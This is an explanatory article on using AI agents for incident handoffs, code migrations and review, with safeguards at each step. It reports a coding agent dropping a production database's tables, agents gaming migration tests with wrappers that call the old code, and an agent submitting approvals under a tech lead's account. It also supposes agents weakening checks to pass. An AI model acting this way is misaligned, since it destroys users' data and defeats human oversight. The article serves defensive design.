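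People are more likely to accept a wrong answer from a source that has usually been right. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. An on-call engineer whose agent has been right all month is in a similar position.

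Tiredness may matter less than haste. In a laboratory simulation of a life-support system, 7 of 16 engineering students followed a wrong automated diagnosis during the day, but only 1 of 16 did so after more than 20 hours awake. The tired students checked more of the data before acting. The groups were small, and staying up all night is different from being woken at 3 a.m., but the result is a reason not to assume that a tired engineer will accept any diagnosis they are given.

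None of these experiments involved on-call engineers, who can often test a diagnosis within minutes by reverting a change. Google's trial, in which an AI-written hypothesis shortened incidents by 10%, suggests that such summaries help on balance. The handoff should keep that benefit while making wrong summaries easier to spot.

Longer explanations don't reliably do this. According to the research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Across five studies with 731 participants, they reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem without help. Doyle is therefore likely to get more help from a link to a graph of the failure rate from 02:20 onwards, with the release marked at 02:47, than from another paragraph of reasoning.

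For simple decisions, making people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's has worked better than giving them explanations. But three similar interventions failed in a study of psychiatric risk assessments. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), asking users to rate how useful each document was before relying on it lowered the combined performance of people and AI, possibly because of the extra mental load. An engineer dealing with failing checkouts would have even less patience for this extra step.

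Lighter prompts look more promising. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found that getting people to examine the assumptions in an AI-written plan reduced both unwarranted acceptance and unwarranted rejection, without adding to their mental load. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested two cues together in a trial with 72 physicians. The physicians saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other models. The combination raised scores by 7.6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

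The model handoff moves slightly in this direction by giving the impact, timeline and evidence before the likely cause. Doyle still gets her ten-second summary, but it covers only how bad the problem is, and she sees the data before the explanation. Nobody has tested this order with on-call engineers, but it adds only a few seconds to her reading, so a team can reasonably try it.

### Passing the plan to a coding agent

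Switching off connection reuse stops the failures, but replacing the defective library requires new code. An operations agent can pass this work to a *coding agent*, a language model with tools for writing and testing code. AWS's agent attaches a specification for this purpose to recommendations that involve code changes. AWS has also published a sample system that connects the operations agent to Kiro, its coding agent:

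1. The operations agent completes a mitigation plan.
2. A script turns the plan's action, reasons and steps into a written prompt.
3. Kiro edits the code on a new branch. Its instructions allow changes to at most three files and forbid new files, deletions and new dependencies. If the prompt is ambiguous, Kiro is supposed to change nothing.
4. Automatic checks count the changed files, look for edits to protected ones and test the syntax.
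5. The system opens a pull request that includes the operations agent's reasoning, and a developer reviews it.

None of the automatic checks test whether the diagnosis is correct. If the operations agent identifies the wrong setting as the cause and Kiro makes a small, valid edit to it, the error reaches the developer with a convincing explanation.

LaunchDarkly, which sells software for switching features on and off, has one agent check the plan for a fix before another changes the code. *Stories from the Factory Floor* (Salem, 2026) describes how a triage agent investigates an alert and, if it has at least medium confidence that the problem is real, writes a plan in a ticket in Jira, a work-tracking program. A validator agent compares the evidence and the plan with the original alert, and can approve, rewrite or reject the plan. After approval, an implementation agent makes the change,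 opens a pull request and asks the on-call engineer to review it.

The ticket replaced an earlier handoff in which the triage agent posted its plan in Slack and added an emoji to start the next agent. Sometimes the emoji didn't trigger anything, and the work stopped without leaving a record that anyone could retry from. Now each ticket's status shows how far the work has got.

Triage and validation run on a stronger model than implementation, since Salem reasons that a cheaper model can carry out a plan that a stronger one has already checked. This saves money, but if the validator misses an error, the code is written by the agent least likely to notice it. Salem reports that the validator catches overconfident plans but doesn't say how often, or how many of the pull requests engineers accepted.

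### Keeping one fault from producing five pull requests

If the same error triggers five alerts, agents may write five plans and open five nearly identical pull requests. LaunchDarkly prevents this with a key made from the parts of a failure that stay the same: the alert's source, the service, the environment, the monitor's name and the error message without its changing details. The triage agent checks for an open ticket with the same key before creating a new ticket. The validator checks again, in case two alerts arrived at nearly the same moment, and the implementation agent checks for an existing pull request.

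AWS relies on a model's judgement instead. Its agent compares each new incident with active investigations from roughly the last 20 minutes and links those that seem related, according to *Autonomous incident response*. An engineer can undo a wrong link.

The two methods catch different duplicates. The shop's website, app and checkout service would each have a different key, so LaunchDarkly's method wouldn't connect their alerts, but AWS's probably would. If the checkout fault came back the next night, LaunchDarkly's key would match, but the first incident would be outside AWS's usual window. A team that builds its own system could use both methods.

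How the earlier ticket ended also matters. LaunchDarkly's agents don't reopen work that a person has declined, but they escalate a fault that returns after a fix. Tickets that still need a person's judgement go into a separate "Waiting" column with a comment saying what to check. If they went into "Won't Fix", the agents would treat the next alert as already declined. Even a genuine refusal can become outdated. For example, an engineer might decline a ticket about closed connections because a planned test caused them. If a real fault produced the same key six months later, the agents would ignore it. Giving each refusal an expiry date would prevent this.

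### Treating the plan as a claim to check

A coding agent usually gets a summary of the investigation, which may leave out doubts about the findings. If the checkout plan says only "fix connection errors", the coding agent might make the service retry every failed request. The errors would disappear from the graph, but the defective library would remain. If a request had gone through and only the reply was lost, the retry might also give the customer a second order.

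The coding agent also inherits mistakes it can't see. Lu and colleagues found that some agents gave up on a source of evidence after one failed or empty query, and that others filled gaps by inventing a cause. Either mistake can still produce a plan that looks sound. A plan can also name the right file and be wrong about the cause. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), agents proposed causes for 12 faults in heavy-vehicle software. In three cases they named a file or module that engineers had repaired, but experts rejected every explanation because the mechanism was wrong. In another case, two experts rated the top hypothesis highly, although it matched nothing in the actual repair. A validator that checks only whether a plan sounds right can make the same mistake.

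The wording of a ticket can steer an agent away from the evidence. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) describes a bug report for ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. The report emphasised how the servers reach agreement, but the decisive error was in one server's log and the defect was in a different part of the code. The agent searched for the report's keywords, missed the right file and produced a coherent but wrong diagnosis.

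The coding agent should therefore reproduce the fault before it edits anything. For the library upgrade, it can turn the 61-second idle-connection check into an automated test, which should fail with the old library and pass with the new one. If the test passes with the old library, either the diagnosis or the test is wrong, and the agent should return the ticket with that result. This requires the handoff to include the original evidence, the rejected hypotheses and the conditions that trigger the fault. The agent should treat all of it as data, since a log entry in the plan may contain an attacker's instructions.

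### Whose name is on the pull request

At LaunchDarkly, a person had to authorise the agents' connection to GitHub, so the agents' pull requests appear under that person's name. Colleagues may assume that an engineer they trust wrote the code and thought it through, when that engineer may never have seen it. GitHub also prevents authors from approving their own pull requests, so if the person who authorised the connection is on call, they can't approve the agent's fix.

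Giving the agent a separate identity, as Google requires, avoids this. But an agent can't be held responsible for a change that causes trouble a month later. Anthropic gives every pull request a named human owner. The shop can do both by listing the coding agent as the author and an engineer as the owner, with a link to the ticket. AWS's sample also puts the investigation's identifier in the branch name, so a reviewer can trace the code to the incident.

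The person who owns the incident doesn't have to own the lasting fix. Doyle's shift ends in the morning, long before the library upgrade will be finished, so someone else has to accept the upgrade under their own name before she closes the incident.

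## Preparing a code migration that can be reviewed and reversed

Doyle's revert changed one setting in one service, and she could have switched it back if it hadn't helped. The library upgrade changes code in 40 services that belong to several teams. A coding agent can write most of that code, but a migration like this is much riskier to delegate than a one-line fix.

### Why the risk grows

Doyle could read her whole change in a few seconds, but nobody can read the changes to 40 services that closely, and each team knows things about its service that aren't written down. The tests missed the original fault, and they might also miss a change in the reply timeout from five seconds in the old library to 30 in the new one. If a migration also alters stored data, the team can't undo some of its steps.

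Small risks also add up. If the agent has a 98% chance of upgrading any one service correctly and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all 40 upgrades succeed is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, so at least one service is more likely than not to break. For a 95% chance of a clean migration, the agent would need a 99.87% chance of success on each service.

The outcomes probably aren't independent, because the same model follows the same instructions in every service. If it handles the new library's timeouts incorrectly, it may repeat the mistake 40 times. This dependence makes a completely clean migration more likely than 45%, but it also means a failure could affect many services at once. Upgrading one service first gives the shop a chance to find a shared mistake early, and releasing the others separately limits the damage from a mistake in only one of them.

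The shop therefore lists every use of the old library, writes down what must stay the same, and upgrades a pilot service. Once the pilot has passed its tests and run well in production, the agent prepares small pull requests for the other services. The teams release the changes in a planned order and remove the old library last.

### Finding every use

A text search for the library's name is a reasonable start, but it can miss code that depends on the library indirectly. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in Google's migration from 32-bit to 64-bit ID numbers, which was needed because 32-bit IDs run out at about 2.1 billion. In the paper's example, an online toy shop tests the first bit of a toy's ID by shifting the number 31 places. With a 64-bit ID the code still compiles, but the 31 has to become 63, and a search for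 the ID's name won't point to that number.

Google's tool starts from the definition of an ID and follows references to it through the code, up to five steps away. The resulting list deliberately includes code that doesn't need changing, so the tool sorts it into places that certainly need a change, those that certainly don't, and those that a model or a developer has to check. The tool can still miss uses more than five steps away, so Google also relies on the owning teams' tests and, for some changes, a gradual release.

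Source code also doesn't show what runs. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at the financial data company Bloomberg, which was changing how its Python programs are packaged. Some programs named packages that they used only in tests, while others loaded plugins that a scan of the code didn't find. Bloomberg therefore compared the code with production logs of which modules each program had loaded. Its engineers consider these logs essential, though they didn't measure how the migration would have gone without them.

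The shop's operations agent can already read this kind of telemetry. The database's connection log might show that a monthly invoicing script, which isn't on anyone's list of services, also uses the old library.

Once the list is complete, the organization can group services that need the same kind of change. Bloomberg first used a model for the grouping, but it could put the same package in different groups on different runs, so Bloomberg switched to a fixed lookup table. It also found that groups of about 20 repositories or fewer weren't worth writing separate instructions for, so the agent produced a rough draft that the owners could finish.

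### Deciding what must stay the same

When an agent fixes a bug, at least one test fails before the change and passes after it. A migration starts from code that already passes its tests, so an agent that changes nothing will pass them too. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a migration as successful only if it removes the old technology from both the code and the build, and leaves everything an outside user can observe unchanged.

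In one study, agents had to move 20 real software projects to a different language, framework, platform or build system. In 30 of 520 runs, the agent's version passed every behavioural test without being a real migration. An agent can do this by writing a thin layer in the new language that passes each call to the old code. At the shop, an agent could do the same by hiding the old library behind functions with the new library's names. The 61-second idle-connection test would probably catch this, and so would a check that the finished program doesn't contain the old library.

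To test the second condition, Hong and colleagues ran the original software, recorded its output and required the new version to match it. When agents moved one web application to a new framework, four different models each ended up failing only one of 21,769 checks, and it was the same check each time. The front page's address ended in `/#/` in the original and `/` in the new version, a seemingly trivial difference that would have broken every saved link.

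Versions with a perfect score could still behave differently from the original. Hong and colleagues gave each version that met both conditions to six more agents. Each agent had an hour to write a test that ran correctly on the original and failed on the new version. The agents found at least one such difference in 60 of 88 cases. In one case, an extra space in an upload request's header sent the request to a different part of the program. The shop can use the same method by giving a second agent both versions of a service and accepting only objections that come with a runnable test.

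For the library upgrade, the list of things to preserve would include timeouts, the number of retries, error codes, text encoding and the maximum number of open connections. Only the handling of idle connections should change.

The migrating agent shouldn't be able to edit the tests used to determine whether it has finished. *CodeMeepo* (2026) presents a system in which agents migrate a repository piece by piece, and each piece is checked with a fixed external test that the agents can't write or change. Because tests can't show that nothing is missing, another model then compares the old and new components and lists gaps and placeholders. Sometimes the tests have to change, as at Google, where they needed larger ID numbers. A person should review those edits separately.

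### From one pilot to many small pull requests

The pilot should be a service that uses the library in the usual way but does little harm if it fails. Product reviews would be a better choice than checkout, as long as the service has quiet periods in which connections go idle. The shop should run the pilot through the nightly backup and a busy weekend, then correct the agent's instructions before the agent starts on the other services.

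Google's tool checks each changed file, starting with the checks that use the fewest resources. It rejects files in which the model changed only the spacing or produced code that doesn't parse. It then asks the model whether the change was necessary, compiles the code and runs the tests. Files that fail go to a developer. Bloomberg sends errors back to the model up to three times, but uses ordinary programs for all its checks. As models improved, its engineers let them write more of the changes but never check them, because one missed error could affect hundreds of repositories.

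Keeping each task small also helps the agent. Corchero and colleagues cite RepoMod-Bench, a benchmark in which the pass rate fell from 91.3% for projects under 10,000 lines of code to 15.3% for those over 50,000.

Splitting the work is harder when the parts depend on each other. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google replaced an old Java library for dates and times that appeared in thousands of places. The migration tool inserted a conversion function wherever a migrated component exchanged dates with one that still used the old library. Each component could then be migrated when its owners had time to review the change.

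Each of the shop's services contains its own copy of the client library, so the services can migrate one at a time. With one pull request per service, the owning team can review its own change and revert it without affecting anyone else. The teams start with services whose failure would do little harm and use a canary release for each change. Checkout should come after several successes but not last, because it is still opening a new connection for every request. Its team should install the new library in one release and switch connection reuse back on in a later one, so that if failures rise, the team can tell from the timing which change to suspect.

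The old library stays in the company's package store until every service, including the monthly invoicing script, has completed a normal cycle on the new one. If the company deletes it earlier, a team that needs to rebuild the previous version of its service may be unable to. After the deletion, the build system should reject the old library, because developers can easily bring it back by copying existing code.

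### Results at Google, at Bloomberg and in a benchmark

The published results are hard to compare because each study counts something different.

| Study and task | Model's share of the work | Human effort | Failures and unfinished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziftci and colleagues: 39 kinds of ID moved to 64 bits in 595 changes | Started 74% of the changes and made 69% of the edits, counted in characters | Three developers over 12 months, with 306 reviewers; half the usual time, by the developers' estimate | People wrote 26% of the changes entirely by hand |
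| Nikolov and colleagues: 5,359 test files moved to a newer testing library | About 87% of the model's code went in unchanged | Three months, limited by the speed of review | Reviewers or developers changed or dropped the rest |
| Nikolov and colleagues: date and time library replaced | Not reported | 89% less time on small groups of files, by experts' estimates | Large groups of connected files still unfinished |
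| Corchero and colleagues: C++ build system replaced, 2,039 pull requests | Extracted the settings; templates wrote the new files | Owners reviewed and released each change | Owners merged 34.2% and rejected 8.1% |
| Corchero and colleagues: Python packaging replaced, 294 pull requests | Wrote the migration | Owners also had to test each change in operation | Owners merged 10.5% and rejected 21.8% |
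| Hong and colleagues: 20 whole projects, 520 runs | All of it | None during the run | 28 runs (5.4%) met every condition |

Google's time savings are plausible but uncertain. The three developers who estimated that the ID migrations took half the usual time had also helped improve the tool, and nobody measured their hours. Nikolov and colleagues report that the model wrote 80% of the modifications in these migrations, but that developers usually had to undo some wrong or unnecessary changes. The share of characters the model wrote is also an imperfect measure of effort, since finding that a 31 should be a 63 can take an hour but changes only two characters.

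Some of the failures at Google happened because the model only reformatted a file, added comments or changed something irrelevant. It did worse in Dart, a programming language that made up little of its training data, and some files were too long for it to process. Good changes were also held up when a team's tests were already failing for another reason, because the tool couldn't distinguish those failures from ones caused by the change. The shop can avoid this by running every service's tests before the migration and fixing those that fail. Google also used the model to remove the code of finished experiments, where tests that covered several experiments at once caused the most trouble.

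Bloomberg's low merge rates are a poor measure of how often the model was wrong. Owners never decided on 57.7% of the C++ pull requests or 67.7% of the Python ones, which had no deadline and competed with other work. Owners rejected a Python pull request in 51 repositories, but in 34 of those they later completed the migration themselves, and in 14 of the 34 they reused most of the model's changes.

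The gap between the two campaigns is more informative. Bloomberg could compile each C++ project and run its tests before asking for review. For Python, it could check that a package built and that the program could print its help text, but a wrong dependency would show up only when the owner ran the program. Corchero and colleagues think this explains much of the gap, though the C++ projects were also more alike and a part-time engineer supported their reviewers. The shop can give its code owners the same advantage as the C++ owners by running the idle-connection test against a real test database before it opens a pull request.

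Compiling and passing tests may still be weaker evidence than Bloomberg's experience suggests. In the benchmark, 34 migrations to a new build system compiled and passed their tests, but the six checking agents found hidden differences in 28 of them. After such a migration, the program may behave correctly while the installed package lacks a file or a description.

The benchmark's 5.4% success rate is low partly because its tasks are much larger than a library upgrade, and a single failed check out of thousands counts as failure. The best configuration, Claude Opus 5 at its second-highest effort setting, succeeded on 5 of 20 projects, and stronger models have appeared since. Among the 340 runs that actually migrated the project, 58% passed at least 99% of the checks, but only 26% passed them all. An agent's draft is therefore often nearly right and can save a lot of work if someone finds the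 remaining errors, but it is dangerous to assume there are none.

### Changing stored data in stages

The usual method for a schema migration, such as splitting the shop's column of customer names into two, is to add the new columns, copy the data into them, switch the code to use them, and then remove the old column. This keeps both forms of the data until the new one is known to work.

| Stage | What the team does | What happens if it rolls back the code |
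|---|---|---|
| Expand | Adds empty columns for first and last names, then releases code that writes names in both forms | The old code works and ignores the new columns |
| Copy | Fills in the new columns for existing customers, in small batches | The old column is still complete |
| Switch | Releases code that reads the new columns but still writes both forms | The old column is still up to date |
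| Remove, part 1 | Releases code that no longer writes the old column | **Names that customers have added or changed since then are missing** |
| Remove, part 2 | Deletes the old column | The old code fails, and the original values exist only in backups |

In the first two stages, the code has to start writing both forms before the copy runs. Otherwise, a customer who changes her name during the copy could end up with the old name in the new columns. If the team goes back to the original code at any point, it has to repeat the copy later, because the original code writes new names only to the old column.

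Rollback starts to lose data when the code stops writing the old column, which is the first part of the removal. For a while, an engineer can repair this by joining the first and last names, but the result may not match what the customer typed, such as "Souza, Anna Maria". After the second part, when the column is dropped, restoring the whole database from a backup would also discard every order placed since the backup. The team should therefore treat the two parts as separate changes with separate approvals. Before dropping the column, it should make a backup and test that the backup can be restored.

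Some database tools help identify the dangerous steps in a migration. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes Prisma 8, which applies schema changes and labels each operation as additive, widening (loosening a limit on what a column can hold), data or destructive. A pipeline can use these labels to block every destructive operation until a person approves it. Prisma also records each database's schema version and will not run a migration that starts from a different one.

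The label would flag the deletion of the name column but not the release that stops writing to it, because that release is an ordinary code change and doesn't alter the schema. Someone has to mark that release in the migration plan.

### A comparison command that emptied a production database

A migration tool can also delete data while it is only preparing a change. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records a case that a developer reported in late July 2026. He had given a coding agent running Claude Opus 5 access to the production database of a personal website and let it repair the schema. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a schema. To do this, the older version of Prisma may need a *shadow database*, a disposable copy that it empties before replaying the project's saved migrations there. The agent entered the production database's address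 as the shadow database, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables.

A Russian news report based on the developer's post, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), adds that the site lost its users, their reviews and nearly 130 catalogue entries. The saved migrations were out of date, so they didn't recreate two of the tables, even as empty ones. Within minutes, the agent identified what had happened and told the developer that it was to blame. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content, partly from backups.

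The case rests on one person's account, but the mechanism is well documented. Prisma's *About the shadow database* warns that using the same address for both databases might delete all the data. People make this mistake too, so a more careful agent would reduce the danger but not remove it. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a customer of the hosting company Railway describes entering the same command by hand and losing every table, with no automatic backups.

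An approval step might not have helped either, because the command sounds like a harmless comparison, and an engineer would have had to notice that one long address in it belonged to production. Madden notes that Prisma emptied the shadow database without asking for confirmation.

Separate credentials for each environment give better protection. A database address usually contains a login, so the agent's environment should hold only logins that work on test and disposable databases. The same mistake could then, at worst, empty a test database. The production login belongs in the release pipeline, which applies a migration after someone has reviewed it. Prisma's command for applying migrations in production doesn't use a shadow database, so the pipeline never needs an address for one. The team should also test that the agent's logins fail on production, since two environments sometimes share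 a password.

Prisma 8 works out a migration by comparing two descriptions of the schema. It doesn't connect to any database to do this, and it no longer uses a shadow database. But Madden, who writes for the company that makes the tool, acknowledges that no tool can stop a process with the production login from connecting directly and running arbitrary commands.

### A rename that replaces a database

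In infrastructure code, changing one word can schedule a deletion. HashiCorp's Terraform creates servers, networks and databases from descriptions in text files. It keeps a record of what it has created and matches each object to the files by its *address*, which combines the object's type with a name chosen by an engineer. If a coding agent tidying the shop's files renames `aws_db_instance.main` to `aws_db_instance.orders`, the database's address changes. According to HashiCorp's *Refactor modules*, Terraform will by default destroy the object at the old address and create another at the new one, so the shop would get an empty database.

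Smith (2026), in *A Terraform Rename Shouldn't Delete Your Database*, relays a warning about this from the founders of Encore, which sells a competing way to manage infrastructure. In their scenario, a reviewer skims a change that looks cosmetic and approves it. The case is hypothetical but follows directly from Terraform's documented behaviour.

The pull request shows only the new name. The consequence appears in the *plan*, Terraform's dry run of the change. Training notes from KodeKloud show the plan for a renamed network, which ends with this line:

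```
Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

A rename should destroy nothing, so this line is enough reason to stop. The remedy is to tell Terraform that the two addresses refer to the same object:

```
moved {
  from = aws_db_instance.main
  to   = aws_db_instance.orders
}
```

The new plan should then show a move, with nothing to create or destroy. The block has to stay in the files until every environment has applied it. If someone deletes it after the shop has applied the rename in staging but not in production, the next production plan will again schedule the database for destruction.

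Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting rejects any plan to destroy a particular object, but it doesn't protect the database from this rename. The setting works only while the object's description remains in the files, according to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*, and the rename removes the description at the old address. The release pipeline should therefore produce the plan itself, attach it to the pull request, and stop if the plan would destroy or replace a database, unless someone has separately approved deleting that database.

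## Reviewing and releasing the proposed change

The coding agent has upgraded the checkout service's library and opened a pull request. The change goes through six steps before it reaches all customers.

1. The pipeline builds the service and runs its tests, including the one that leaves a connection idle for 61 seconds.
2. A reviewer who didn't write the change reads it, then approves it or asks for corrections.
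3. The repository runs the checks again on the latest shared code and merges the change.
4. The pipeline sends 5% of checkout requests to the new version, as a canary release.
5. If the canary stays healthy, the pipeline raises the share in stages to 100%.
6. An engineer or the operations agent confirms that failures and response times are no worse than before.

Step 3 repeats the checks because two pull requests that each pass alone can fail when combined. For example, one may rename a function while the other adds a call to the old name.

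A change can pass the checks and still be unsafe in production. *Agent responsibly*, based on a talk at the web hosting company Vercel, gives the example of a database query that passes its tests but reads every row of the production table. A test database with 50 customers wouldn't reveal the problem. Code from agents also tends to come with a polished description and reasonable tests, so reviewers can't use sloppiness as a warning sign.

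### Settings that enforce the steps

The shop can enforce the most important rules in its repository and pipeline, so that they don't depend on the agent following its instructions. On GitHub, the settings could look like this.

| Rule | Setting | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| No direct changes to the shared code | Protect the main branch, require pull requests and allow no exceptions for administrators | The agent adds code that nobody has checked |
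| No self-approval | Require approval from a code owner, and list only people as code owners | The agent approves its own work through a second account |
| Review again after new commits | Cancel existing approvals when someone adds a commit | The agent adds code after the reviewer has finished reading |
| Release credentials that the author lacks | Store production credentials in a protected environment that needs a named person's approval | The agent releases the change itself |
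| No agent edits to the checks | Withhold permission to edit pipeline files, and require a code owner's approval for changes to existing tests | The agent makes a failing check pass by weakening it |

The last rule matters because many pipelines use the version of the checks defined in the pull request. An agent that could edit the pipeline file could replace the tests with a command that always succeeds, and the reviewer would see a green tick.

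These settings only work if the agent can't use a person's login. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026), which the site labels as AI-generated, summarises an audit by Adam Manji, technical lead at the startup Bashi AI. Of 263 merges that needed a second person's approval, 71 had only approvals that a coding agent had submitted through Manji's account. GitHub recorded those approvals as his, and he had kept no record of which approvals he had decided himself.

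Anthropic's training lesson *CI/CD integration and deployment* uses a separate deployment server and token for each environment. The job that releases to staging holds only the staging token, so the production server rejects it. In production, the agent may check the status of a release or roll it back, but it can't start one until a release manager has authorised it. A small program checks for the authorisation before each release, and if it fails to run, the release doesn't happen.

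### Four times as many changes

The settings can require a review but can't ensure that the reviewer is careful. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that line-by-line review won't keep up with the volume of code that agents produce. Engineering organisations hope to quadruple the number of changes they make, while the time people have for review stays roughly the same. Google expects tired reviewers to start approving changes without really reading them.

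Suppose the shop's engineers have 200 minutes a day for review. They can spend 20 minutes on each change if there are 10 a day, but only 5 if there are 40. In 20 minutes a reviewer can look up how the new library handles timeouts and compare it with the old one, but 5 minutes leaves little time to do more than read the description and skim the code. Spending 20 minutes on each of 40 changes would take 800 minutes a day, or four times as many reviewers.

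Some companies already have more changes than this example suggests. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that changes per day in Anthropic's main repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers in which 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in finding that review capacity is a bottleneck.

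Public repositories offer mixed evidence on whether people have stopped reviewing code changes. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the usual level for human-written ones. But for 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if those examinations count as independent, and less if they don't.

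*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares agent-written and human-written pull requests in the same repositories. Agents were the only reviewers for 57.6% of the agent-written pull requests that had a recorded review. Review records are a poor measure of how carefully people check changes, because someone can read a change closely without commenting or approve it without reading it.

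Google's answer is to have people review designs, intentions and policies before an agent writes the code. For the library upgrade, an engineer would approve the release plan and the list of behaviours that must not change. This would take much less time than reading the code in 40 services, and it might catch a missing timeout before the agent repeated the mistake in every service.

Review probably wouldn't have prevented the original fault. "Reuse database connections to save time" is a sensible design, and the one-line change in release 412 implemented it correctly. The defect was in the old library's code and wasn't visible in the design or the changed line.

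### How many defects review agents find

If people read less of the code, agents have to find more of the defects. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 1,000 past pull requests from 98 public projects, each containing a bug that developers had confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had found half of these bugs before the merge, and people discovered the rest only afterwards.

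The agents reviewed each change as it stood at the time, without being told that it contained a bug. A review counted as successful if one of its top five comments identified the bug. The best agent used Claude Opus 5.

| Reviewer | Bugs people found before the merge | Bugs people found after the merge | All bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Best agent | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
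| Both | 100% | 64.2% | 82.1% |

The agent found almost two thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had missed. Each review cost about $3 and took ten minutes. This doesn't show that the agent is a better reviewer than a person, because the human figures follow from how Yang and colleagues chose the cases. Progress was fast, since the best Claude model of February 2026 had found only 47.7% of all the bugs.

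Several of the weaknesses matter for operations work. The odds that an agent found the bug were about half as high when the pull request was a bug fix as when it added a feature. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent focuses on whether the fix works and checks less for what else it might break. Agents also did worse on large changes and on bugs that weren't visible in the changed lines. On 800 pull requests from one company's private code, where such bugs were more common, performance dropped by up to 25.5%.

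The review agents opened the file with the defect in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. A pull request from an operations agent comes with a long and convincing explanation, which could mislead a review agent in the same way.

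Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) got much lower numbers in *CR-Bench-v2*. They tested nine systems on 174 pull requests from Python projects, each with one known defect, and the best system found about a third of the defects. The models were older, and the simpler of the two set-ups they built showed the model only the changed lines. One commercial product, Gemini Code Assist, wrote comments that were useful 78% of the time but found just 8.1% of the known defects. A team that judges a review agent by whether its comments seem helpful could therefore think it much safer than it is. Pereira and colleagues advise using agents to assist reviewers, not to decide whether a change may be merged.

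Comments also take time to read. The best agent in Yang and colleagues' test wrote about six per review. At 40 changes a day, that is roughly 250 comments, and reading them at half a minute each would take more than two of the reviewers' three hours and 20 minutes. Many won't lead to a code change. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted 16.6% of agents' code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of people's.

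The coding agent can deal with most of these comments before a person sees the pull request. The team that makes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has several agents look for bugs and others vote on whether each finding is real. Claude usually fixes the confirmed bugs before it asks for a person's attention. This can take many rounds of review. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request that went through more than 50 in one night. With a limit of perhaps five rounds, after which an engineer takes over, the shop would find out early that an agent is stuck.

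### When two reviewers miss the same defect

A second reviewer helps only with defects the first one missed. Suppose a change contains one of 100 possible defects, of which a human reviewer would miss 40 and an agent would miss 50.

If their errors are independent, the agent also misses half of the 40 defects that the human misses, so 20 get past both. If their errors overlap as much as possible, the agent's 50 misses include all 40 of the human's, so 40 defects get through and the agent's review adds nothing. The agent's miss rate is the same in both cases, so the shop can't use it to determine how much protection the second review gives.

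Yang and colleagues' results suggest that people and agents tend to miss some of the same bugs. The best agent missed 20.4% of the bugs that people had found before the merge, but 35.8% of those that people had missed. If the errors had been independent, the two rates would have been about equal. The agent still found 64.2% of the bugs that people had missed, which is a good reason to use both.

The combined figure of 82.1% also depends on people reviewing as carefully when they can see the agent's comments as they did without them. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews drew expert developers' attention to minor issues. The developers found more of those, but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time. The shop could ask its reviewers to look at the riskiest part of a change before they open the agent's comments.

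Two agents are more likely to miss the same error, especially if they run on the same model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewing agent without a specification can compare the code only with itself. If the agent that wrote the code misunderstood its purpose, a similar model may find the result reasonable. Using a different company's model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer.

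Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by a Claude model. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest other model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Starting the review in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced the code, made no significant difference by itself.

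Google requires the agent that writes the code to be isolated from any agent that writes tests for it or reviews it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want to keep the coding agent's assumptions from spreading to the agents that check its work. Song's experiment suggests that separate sessions may not be enough. At the shop, the review agent could run on a different model and receive the original ticket, the list of behaviour to preserve and the idle-connection test. It would read the coding agent's description only after listing its own concerns. It should also not have permission to edit the code it reviews, because otherwise it would be checking its own work in the next round.

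### What happens to agents' code after the merge

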